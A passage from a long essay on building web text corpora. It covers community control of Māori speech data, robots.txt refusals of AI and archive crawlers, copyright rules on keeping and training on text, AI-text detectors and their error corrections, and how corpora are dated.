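The alliance wrote CARE to accompany FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds the question of whether others should use a dataset, even if they can.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system. It declined to give them to outside companies, and its license allows only uses that benefit Māori. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose training data included about 1,400 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for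 permission. Using written Māori raises the same issue of permission.

Te Hiku's supporters argue that people gave their voices to help revive a language that schools had once punished children for speaking. An outside company could sell products built from those recordings back to the speakers, or spread errors that learners can't yet recognize. Te Hiku showed that a community can keep control of its recordings and still have speech technology.

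The main argument against withholding data is that it rarely keeps a language out of models. Whisper learned Māori without Te Hiku's recordings, and public broadcasters supplied 6.8% of the Māori pages in FineWeb2. If communities withhold their best material, developers may train on scripture and machine translation instead, and the models will handle the language badly. Few communities have a broadcaster with engineers, so most could not follow Te Hiku's example. It is also often unclear who may decide for all speakers of a language, including those who have moved abroad.

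I find the case for control strongest for text that isn't yet public.

Once a page is in an open crawl, a license can do little to control how it is used. Before that happens, a community can ask an archive it trusts to keep dated copies, then decide later whether anyone may train on them. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, with tools that help communities work out what data their language needs while keeping ownership of that data and the right to consent to its use.

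### Testing a model in a language with little text

A shortage of text also makes it hard to measure how well a model knows a language. For many of the rarest languages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found no test material separate from the training data, and concluded that nobody can currently measure language identification meaningfully for them. Some volunteers had little text to mark in their own language because the researchers could find few documents.

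For languages with little web text, the usual substitutes are the Bible and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Both exist in hundreds of languages, but the declaration has only about 90 lines in each, and developers have often already trained their models on the Bible. A model could do well on either text and still fail to understand everyday writing, such as a message about a bus timetable.

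Speakers can write new test material. For *M-GATE*, three professional linguists per language wrote sentences that test difficult points of grammar, checked one another's work, and supplied 100 sentences in each of 30 languages. This works even for Fijian, which has about 2,000 pages in a typical crawl. But it requires trained linguists and an agreed standard for judging answers. Burkert and colleagues left out Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two writing systems.

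Testing whether a model understands how people wrote in the past requires writing from that time, such as posts from a Kurdish forum in 2010, rather than new sentences. If all the surviving posts go into training, none will be left for a test.

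## Who can refuse to be archived, and what do refusals do to the record?

The owner of a website can refuse to let an archive copy it, even when other people wrote the text. Since 2023 many owners have done this to keep AI companies out, and hundreds of news sites now refuse the Internet Archive as well. News outlets rated highly for accuracy refuse AI crawlers far more often than outlets rated poorly, so refusals affect both the amount and the kind of text in newer crawls.

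### How a site refuses

Most owners who refuse do so with a robots.txt file at the top level of the site. A crawler is supposed to read this file before it fetches anything else. The following file turns away two crawlers completely and keeps all others out of one directory:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, and archive.org_bot is one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. In a site's robots.txt file, "Disallow: /" asks a crawler to stay out of the whole site, and "User-agent: *" applies a rule to every crawler the file doesn't name.

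Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Ignoring the file is bad etiquette but not illegal, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite research showing that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

Some archives obey robots.txt less strictly. The Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) announced that the archive was moving away from relying on these files, after ignoring them on American government and military sites had caused no problems. Until then, a new robots.txt file could also hide a site's old captures. If a business closed and the next owner of its domain name refused crawlers, readers lost access to years of earlier pages. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service for libraries,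 lets its users ignore robots.txt for a particular site.

An owner can enforce a refusal by setting the server to identify the crawler by its name or network address and send back an error. Many owners leave this to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large number of sites. The Associated Press, *Time*, *The Atlantic* and Reddit have signed up with it to block AI crawlers.

Blocking a crawler doesn't affect the copies an archive already has. To have those hidden or removed, the site's owner has to ask the archive or make a legal demand, such as a copyright takedown notice. Excluding a site can take years of captures away from readers at once. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that readers who look up the *Des Moines Register* in the Wayback Machine now get a message that the address "has been excluded".

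People who write text on the web usually have less say over whether it is archived than the site's owner does. Reddit's users wrote its posts, but the company decides which crawlers may copy them. Communities that want authority over text in their language have the same problem when that text is on other people's sites.

### Why refusals aimed at AI companies also stop archives

Robots.txt rules apply to crawlers, regardless of how the text is later used. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 55.6% had a robots.txt file. Of the files they collected, 64.1% contained only rules addressed to all crawlers. If an owner uses such a file to block AI companies from a whole site, it also blocks every archive that obeys the file.

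Naming the crawlers doesn't fully solve the problem. Of the million sites, 9.5% completely barred Common Crawl's crawler, almost as many as barred GPTBot (10.6%), presumably because so many developers train on Common Crawl's data. Historians and linguists use the same crawls, so they lose those pages too.

The Internet Archive raises a different problem because it shows its copies on its own website. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes the developer Nick Heer, who points out that neither the archive nor AI companies apply the original site's rules to archived copies. An AI crawler could obey *The New York Times*'s rules at nytimes.com and still fetch the same article from web.archive.org. The *Times* can prevent this only by keeping the archive from getting the article or persuading the archive to restrict access.

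### The dispute over the Wayback Machine

Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would let the Wayback Machine archive only its home page. The Verge's *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* reported that the block would cover posts, comments and profiles, and that Reddit said AI companies had scraped its data from the archive. Mike Masnick of Techdirt attributes the decision to Reddit's wish to sell licenses to its content. Both explanations may be true. Future captures will show which posts were popular on a given day but almost none of the conversation.

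*The New York Times* began blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers at the server in late 2025, and also added archive.org_bot to its robots.txt file. *The Guardian* still lets the crawler in, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and out of the archive's API, which programs use to request data. The archive can therefore keep collecting *Guardian* articles, and could open them to readers later.

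Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, has counted the refusals twice. Its reporters checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites in a database kept by the journalist Ben Welsh. In January 2026, 241 sites refused at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive, and all but one of these also refused Common Crawl. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper publisher, owned at least 80% of the 241. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the count had reached 382 by May. Of those, 342 were local and 93% were American.

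The increase of 141 probably overstates the number of new refusals. Between the two counts, the reporters added another Internet Archive crawler, Heritrix, to their list and checked sites outside Welsh's database. Some of the added sites may already have been refusing in January. The sample also isn't random, so it can't show what share of American local news sites refuse.

The counts also don't measure how many captures the archive has lost. Some robots.txt files block crawlers that the Wayback Machine doesn't use, according to its director, Mark Graham. WIRED's article reports a count of 23 major news sites that block one of these crawlers, "ia_archiverbot". Blocking it shows that a publisher wants to refuse archiving, but wouldn't stop the archive from capturing the site.

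Captures can also fall for reasons unrelated to refusals. Nieman Lab's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* examined the home pages of 100 major news sites. The Wayback Machine showed 1.2 million captures of them from 1 January to 15 May 2025, but only 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October, a drop from about 89 captures per site per day to 11. A "breakdown" in some of the archiving projects caused the drop, so a gap in the record doesn't necessarily mean that a publisher blocked archiving.

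The blocks were still in place in June 2026, when Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) reported more than 20,000 signatures on a petition against them. In October the *Times*, the news agency AFP and *The Economist* joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, 2026). The Internet Archive and two journalism organizations are running a project to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027 to preserve their own work, according to Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive*.

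### How strong is the publishers' case?

Publishers object that the archive gives away text they want to license. A *Times* spokesperson complained that the Wayback Machine provides "unfettered access" to its articles without authorization. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at *The Guardian*, worried most that AI companies could use the API to request articles in bulk. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* let in OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and refused others. An AI company has less reason to sign such an agreement if it can get the same text free from an archive.

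Graham answered in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that these fears are "understandable, but unfounded". The archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new kinds of scraping. Its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. Deck and Tameez also note that no news publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had scraped its articles through the Wayback Machine.

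"Unfounded" is too strong, though. Reddit says it has seen such scraping. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* mentions a 2023 analysis by *The Washington Post* that found data from the Internet Archive in major training datasets. It also quotes Graham James, a *Times* spokesman, as saying that AI companies are using *Times* articles from the archive, but it gives no evidence for this. It is unclear how much text anyone can still extract under the archive's current limits, but a publisher doesn't have to wait for proof before closing an obvious route to its articles.

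Blocking the crawler is a poor way to stop AI companies from getting a publisher's articles through the archive, because the archive still holds the older articles and the companies still have whatever they collected earlier. Readers, however, lose the evidence of later changes, such as a correction to the reported attendance at a council hearing. EFF argues that publishers should settle their dispute with AI companies in court and leave nonprofit archives out of it.

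The loss is likely to be worst for local news. More than 2,100 American newspapers have closed since 2004, and a closed paper's website may have no one to maintain it. The *Times* is in less danger, but the Internet Archive says a senior researcher there told Graham that the Wayback Machine had material the paper couldn't find in its own archives.

*The Guardian*'s arrangement seems the better model because it blocks the access that worries publishers while letting the archive keep collecting. A more cautious publisher could agree with the archive that no one may read the captures for a set number of years.

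### How refusals change the mix of text

Refusals change the mix of text in a crawl as well as its size, because some kinds of sites refuse much more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a quarter of the thousand most visited sites refused GPTBot, compared with a tenth of the top million and 4% of shopping sites. They also checked 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, an American ratings site, had rated for accuracy and political leaning.

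| Rating of the outlet | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Suppose high-accuracy and low-accuracy outlets each published half of a web's pages, and refusing outlets were no larger than others. A crawler that obeyed these refusals could fetch 44.6% of the accurate outlets' pages and 96.3% of the inaccurate ones'. The accurate outlets would then supply 44.6 / (44.6 + 96.3), or about 32%, of the crawl.

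Politics may have little to do with the decision to refuse. Large professional newsrooms have lawyers and valuable articles to license, and they may be more likely to get good ratings. But the pattern doesn't depend on ratings from a single site. The researchers also classified about 15,000 domains by how often registered Democrats and Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Among domains with a fairly balanced audience, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of domains with a strongly partisan audience on either side. This gap has opened since September 2022, before ChatGPT, when 2.6% of the balanced domains and 3.0% of the partisan ones refused Common Crawl.

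It is harder to say how much this has changed training corpora. By the study's count, the share of text from strongly partisan domains in FineWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, a relative increase of about 12%. Its discussion gives much larger increases, 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, comparing the periods before and after 2023. The study doesn't explain the difference or claim that refusals caused the rise. I trust the direction of the change more than either estimate of its size.

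The researchers also found no decline in educational quality. The share of FineWeb text that passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. That is reassuring for developers who want explanatory text, but a classifier that favors lessons would hardly detect the loss of good news reporting.

These refusals make old crawls more valuable. More than 20% of the text FineWeb-Edu took from pre-2024 crawls came from domains that, by August 2025, no longer let Common Crawl fetch the same pages. Anyone who obeys robots.txt can no longer collect that text from the live sites. Collectors who want a balanced record of news should protect those crawls first, then seek agreements with the accurate outlets that now refuse crawling. Crawling more of the sites that still allow it would make the imbalance worse.

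Robots.txt files also understate how many owners object. Shayne Longpre led a 2024 audit that compared these files with sites' terms of service. In the corpus C4, robots.txt restricted about 5% of the text, while the terms of service restricted 45%. For the most actively maintained sources in C4, the robots.txt figure was at least 28%. A crawler can't reliably interpret legal prose, so it may collect text from an owner who has forbidden it.

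### The right to keep a copy and the right to train on it

Blocking a crawler prevents an archive from keeping a page, showing it to readers or supplying it for training. The law often treats these as separate acts, as three European rules show.

| Rule | Who may keep a copy | Who may read it | Who may train on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal deposit in the UK | Six deposit libraries | Readers on library premises | Deposit law grants no right to train |
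| EU research exception | Research and heritage institutions | Researchers at those institutions | The same institutions, for scientific research |
| EU general exception | Anyone with lawful access, as long as the analysis requires it | The exception grants no right to publish | Anyone with lawful access, unless the owner has objected |

Legal deposit requires publishers to give their national library a copy of what they publish. Denmark extended it to websites in 2005 and the UK did so in 2013, so their libraries can copy the country's sites without permission. Denmark's national web archive ignores robots.txt because news sites and political parties were among those with the strictest files. Deposit law protects the record well against refusals, but model builders can make little use of text they can't take out of the library. The United States has no comparable requirement for most websites,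 which is one reason refusing the Internet Archive does so much damage to the record there.

The two EU exceptions come from the 2019 copyright directive and cover text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of text by software. Owners can opt out of the general exception, for example with a machine-readable notice, but not the research exception. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such notices. A European library may therefore be allowed to keep and study a page that a company isn't allowed to train on. Encouragingly for nonprofit collectors, a Hamburg court in 2024 applied the research exception to LAION, a nonprofit that had built an image dataset for AI training, even though companies could use the dataset too.

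American courts decide such questions under fair use, which allows some uses of protected work without permission. They consider the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use covered training on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but not keeping pirated books in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The court allowed training but not keeping the pirated copies, the reverse of a deposit library's position. The right to keep a text can therefore depend on how the collector got it.

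Other judges have been less favorable to developers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before the court but warned that training without permission would often be unlawful, because models could flood the market with competing works. In February 2025 another federal court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a rival research tool. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that song lyrics OpenAI's models had memorized were copies, and that the mining exceptions didn't cover them.

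These decisions all came from trial courts, and none concerns a web archive. EFF thinks there is a strong case that training is fair use, while the *Times* and other publishers were still suing OpenAI and Microsoft over it in May 2026. Collectors can keep captures under whatever right they have now and decide about training later.

People who appear in a text may also want it removed. The EU's data protection law lets them ask an organization to erase their personal data, but the organization can refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest or historical research. A national library is more likely to qualify for that exception than a company collecting text for a commercial model.

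Courts have also protected people without destroying the record. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an order that made the newspaper *Le Soir* remove a driver's name from an old online article about a fatal accident. The paper could keep the original in its archive. Erasure is more difficult once a developer has trained a model on a page, because deleting the page doesn't remove what the model learned from it. If a corpus records the address of every text, its builders can at least remove erased pages before training the next model.

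### The dispute over AI preference signals

A standard way to say "archive this, but don't train on it" would remove much of the conflict. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a group in January 2025 to work on one. Its proposed signals would let owners state which uses of a page they accept, so they could allow crawling but refuse training.

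The group had hoped to finish by that September, but the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes how a final call for comments brought unexpected objections. An IETF summary of the November meeting (2025) describes the group as "back to square one", with new target dates in August 2026. The August draft of Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

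Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Search engines now write answers with language models, so it is hard to separate search from AI use. Notes from March 2026 in IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials* record the worry that sites refusing AI training would also drop out of search results. Members had by then removed many of the disputed terms. The headings of IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that they were still discussing whether to define the categories by purpose or by technology, and how the signals should relate to existing law.

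Some defenders of the open web don't want such signals at all. Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, urged the group not to add AI features to robots.txt because he feared that courts or legislators would make the files binding. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, Kahle describes an entry on the Library of Congress website that did not match the library's policy but that nobody could get removed. In June 2026 Tori Noble argued on Techdirt that some companies were trying to build their business models into internet standards in ways that would harm journalists, researchers and archives that also rely on crawling.

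Kahle's example shows why a robots.txt entry is weak evidence of what an institution wants, and a binding rule would make old mistakes more harmful. But owners already refuse archives because they have no other dependable way to refuse training. A signal that clearly exempted preservation would leave archives better off than they are now, even if some AI companies ignored it, though a vague signal could give owners a new reason to block archives.

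Archives can save the owner's instructions along with each page. WARC files already store the HTTP headers that came with the page, and Common Crawl keeps dated copies of robots.txt files. With both, someone who wants to train on a page in 2040 could check what its owner allowed when it was captured.

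## How can anyone tell that people wrote a text?

A page's wording alone can rarely prove that a person wrote it. Software that looks for signs of AI writing can give useful estimates for millions of pages at once, but it makes many mistakes about individual pages. For any one text, a record of when a crawler captured it and who produced it is usually better evidence than its style.

### How detectors work

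Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model mostly writes words that another language model would predict, so the detector runs the text through a model and checks how well the model predicts each word. If the predictions are unusually good, the detector flags the text as AI-written.

An unusual subject makes both human and machine text harder to predict. Binoculars, a free detector, corrects for this by using two similar models. It divides one model's perplexity on the text by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other on the same passage. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

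Other detectors are classifiers that developers train on labeled examples of human and AI writing. For example, Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, is built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Classifiers can pick up subtle patterns in word choice and sentence structure, but they can also learn irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples, such as how fluent the writing is.

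Both kinds can go out of date. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to find websites whose prose is mostly AI-written. In 2025, Binoculars detected nearly all the test sites made for the study with the AI tool from Wix, a website-building company. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, Binoculars missed all 67 new test sites. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all 67 new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

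Rewording defeats some detectors too. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites a test in which paraphrasing cut the success rate of one detector, which relies on how predictable the text is, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Madler instead looked at how company blog posts are organized, including which points they make, in what order and with what evidence. A classifier using only these features separated posts captured before ChatGPT from AI versions with an F1 score of 97.0 out of 100, and 96.1 after the models had reworded their posts. The test covered one kind of writing and five models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on forum posts or parish newsletters.

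### How to correct a raw count

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it does not flag. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 misses 10% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones.

The raw flag rate r, the share of all pages that the detector flags, therefore mixes correct flags with mistakes. If p is the true AI-written share:

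r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector in the example flags 23.1% of a crawl, the estimated share of AI-written pages is (0.231 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 24%. The two figures are close because the false positives nearly offset the AI-written pages that the detector misses. In a crawl with no AI-written pages, the same detector would still flag 2%. The flagged share is too high when the true share is below about 17% and too low when it is above that.

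The correction needs error rates that hold for the pages being studied. Visokay and colleagues measured specificity by running their detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022 and treating nearly every flag as a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those crawls, even though they had set its threshold to flag only 1% of human text in a standard test collection. To check that the flags were mistakes, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

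Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues relied on text generated for testing, and their statistical model allowed the error rates to change once after 2021. The model also used Binoculars on pages with English text, but Binoculars was barely better than chance on real web pages. In recent crawls, it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Their estimates therefore depend mainly on Open Pangram.

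### How much of the web is AI-written

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. Their sample of 5.1 million pages covers all languages but leaves out pages with very little text.

Other researchers counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial version of Pangram on the earliest Wayback Machine captures of English pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, counted only articles, while He and Govindan counted whole sites.

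| Source | What was counted | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites | Mid-2025 | Up to 35% |
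| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | About 50% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived English sites, mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | At least 20.9% |

The share is higher among new pages than among all pages because many older pages are still online. The two 35% figures are a year apart, so they agree less closely than they seem to. Only 10% to 15% of Pew's pages had a publication date in their code, and those pages may not be typical. Some of the pages that Dolezal and colleagues counted as new may have been online for years before the Wayback Machine found them.

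The trend is also uncertain. Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles had been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both could be right, because the share of all pages can keep rising as new pages accumulate, even if the AI-written share of new pages stays the same. In He and Govindan's study, the measured share of new sites fell from 25.0% in the first half of 2025 to 20.9% a year later. They suspect that Binoculars was missing text from newer models, so the drop probably doesn't mean people were using AI less.

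AI-written text is unevenly spread across the web. In the August 2026 crawl, Visokay and colleagues estimated its share at 11.6% for pages on the most linked domains and 27.5% for pages on the least linked. The share was 29.5% on .com domains but only about 6% on .gov and .edu. These gaps remained when the researchers compared pages with a similar mix of languages and lengths.

The share was also lower on pages with no English, at 17.0%, but this estimate is much less certain. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% as the researchers varied their assumptions, while the English figure changed by little more than a percentage point. Their test collection covered only some languages and used text from 2023 models. It is also unclear how the detectors treat translations. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's documentation lists AI translations as outside the scope of its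 commercial detector. The 17.0% therefore can't be applied to any particular language, especially one whose web pages are largely machine-translated.

### Why two studies of Common Crawl disagree

Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is more than three times Pew's, although both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl captures from the same summer.

Differences in the text each study analyzed explain much of the gap. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with too little of it. Pew Research Center used all the body text that Common Crawl provides, including menus, and set no minimum length. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without extraction, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures. They present this as consistent with Pew's result, but Pew's 10% is below that range.

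The thresholds also differed. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and Pew flagged pages that scored at least 0.2, a cutoff it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. At that cutoff, Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found 4.5% in their old crawls, so their setup probably flagged pages more readily.

Pew also did not correct for detector errors. If the detector's specificity was 0.99 and its sensitivity was 0.72, as Visokay and colleagues measured on one English test collection, the formula gives (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.99 − 1), so correction alone would have raised the estimate only from 10% to about 13%.

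Weighting probably matters least. Visokay and colleagues sampled extra pages from well-linked domains, then weighted the results to match the whole crawl. Pew drew its pages at random, so each counted equally. The definition of an English page may matter more. Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% leaves out pages that mix English with another language, whose AI-written share was 20.2%. Including them would lower the English figure to about 28%.

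The higher estimate is more relevant to corpus builders, because they also extract the main text and discard very short pages. Pew's 10% applies to raw crawler captures, and is probably too low even for those.

### What cleaning leaves behind

A corpus builder might use a detector to remove AI-written pages. The AI-written share of the pages that remain would be:

p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

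Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages, of which 24% are AI-written, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. It removes 2,160 of the 2,400 AI-written pages and 152 of the 7,600 human ones. That leaves 7,688 pages, and 240 of them, about 3%, are AI-written.

The result is much worse outside English. On a test collection in other languages, Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivities of 0.151 for Binoculars, 0.363 for Open Pangram and 0.708 for Pangram's commercial detector. The table applies these sensitivities to 10,000 non-English pages, 17% of them AI-written, again with an assumed specificity of 0.98.

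| Detector | AI-written pages left | Human pages removed | AI-written share after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 1,443 | 166 | 15.1% |
| Open Pangram | 1,083 | 166 | 11.7% |
| Pangram's commercial detector | 496 | 166 | 5.8% |

Binoculars would remove 423 pages, 39% of them written by people. That is too much human text to lose just to reduce the AI-written share from 17% to 15%, especially in a language that has little text.

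The remaining AI-written text matters more for some uses than for others. A developer training a general model could probably tolerate 3%, since models whose training data was one-third rewritten text did well in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. A linguist counting rare words might not, because even a few thousand generated pages could distort the count.

Judging a site by several pages instead of one reduces the errors. When He and Govindan used a single page per site, they wrongly labeled up to 0.7% of human sites as AI-written and missed about 15% of AI-written ones. With 15 pages per site, those figures fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. But only about 9% of the sites they sampled had 15 pages with enough suitable text, so this method can't be used on most small sites.

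### Which human writing detectors flag

Detectors are much more likely to wrongly flag some kinds of human writing as machine-written than others. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by people writing in English as a second language. On texts from 2018 to 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 0%, a trained classifier called RoBERTa flagged 93%, and an older predictability measure flagged 100%. After a native speaker edited the manuscripts, some detectors were more likely to flag them and others less likely, even though the author and the content were the same.

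Pages that mix English with another language are especially likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of such pages in Visokay and colleagues' old crawls. If that rate held and the detector caught 72% of AI-written pages, about 61% of the bilingual pages it removed from the August 2026 crawl would be human-written. The false flags tended to cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them and that better text extraction might help.

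Predictability measures also tend to flag text that language models have effectively memorized. The method from He and Govindan labeled a site that hosts the Bible as AI-written, and it flagged a shopping site because of its standard disclaimers. Scripture makes up much of the available text in many small languages, so such a filter could remove a large part of a corpus.

Short texts are also hard to classify. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of up to 10 words as machine-written, and 17.9% of those with 11 to 50 words. A dataset builder who used it to filter individual forum comments would discard many that people wrote.

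Other pages are written by people and AI together. Someone might write a post in Yoruba-influenced English and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on essays that people had written with a model, which typically supplied about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these essays and Binoculars flagged 34%. The detectors set different boundaries between human and AI text, so neither result is simply wrong. A builder who wants facts about local life may want to keep a jointly written page, while someone studying how people write would leave it out.

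Builders can avoid many of these losses by storing the detector's score with each page instead of deleting the page. They can apply a better detector later, or choose different thresholds for different uses. They have little reason to use a detector on pages captured before 2022, because Open Pangram would discard about one in 22 English-only pages from those years and remove almost no chatbot text.

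A detector's flag is also weak grounds for accusing a writer. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when the researchers wrote their paper.

### Evidence from outside the text

An early capture date is the best available evidence that people wrote the text in a large collection. Visokay and colleagues, He and Govindan, and Madler all used old captures as examples of human writing.

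A date before 2022 rules out chatbots, but the web already contained template spam, automated earnings reports and machine translations, and a few people were using earlier language models. Pangram's commercial detector found almost no AI text in the old crawls, but Dolezal and colleagues report that a previous version failed to recognize text from two of OpenAI's older models, so it may have missed some. A collector who wants human writing from 2015 still has to filter out spam and machine translations.

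The captured text itself has to be old, because an old web address is poor evidence that people wrote the text. Of the mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing searches, 67.6% had an archived page from before 2023. In 1997, for example, CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, but the site later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

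A named author doesn't prove much either. He and Govindan found a site about employee benefits that used the same author's name throughout, although its later posts appeared to be AI-written. They also found 18 sites, with over 290,000 posts in total, that each credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

Publication by a known institution is better evidence that people wrote a text, because readers can ask the institution how it works and it has a reputation to lose. The low shares of AI text on .gov and .edu domains fit this, though a share of 6% means some AI text is still present. Newspapers also use AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly at small local outlets. A collector who wants new writing from a small local paper should ask its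 editor which articles involved AI and save the answer with the captured pages.

Drafts and editing records can support a claim that people wrote a text. The editing company that supplied Park and colleagues' manuscripts keeps the versions from before and after editing. Its rules let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite text. These records show what the editor changed, but not whether the author used a chatbot before sending the manuscript.

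Dolezal and colleagues suggest moving towards cryptographic proof of human origin, with standards similar to C2PA, which attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a file. The writer or publisher signs the text with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the text hasn't changed since. An archive would have to keep the original file and its signature, because the signature would no longer match text extracted for a corpus. But a signature shows only who vouched for the text, so somebody can still paste a chatbot's answer into a document and sign it.

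AI companies can mark their models' output instead. Madler reports that Anthropic introduced a watermark in August 2026 and that the company says it survives light editing but not complete rewording. A watermark is good evidence that a model produced a text, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person wrote it, because the text may have been reworded or may come from a model that adds no watermark.

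## How is a corpus dated, and what do models trained on dated text show?

Most builders of dated web corpora sort pages by the day a crawler fetched them. This reliably keeps later text out, but it doesn't show when the text was written, so a corpus for 2015 also contains writing from many earlier years. Models trained on such corpora show little sign of knowledge from after their cutoff. Researchers who use scanned books and newspapers have had more trouble keeping later text out, because one wrong date in a library catalog can let in text from decades later.

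### What each kind of date proves

A web page can have three kinds of date, set by different people or machines.

| Kind of date | Who sets it | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
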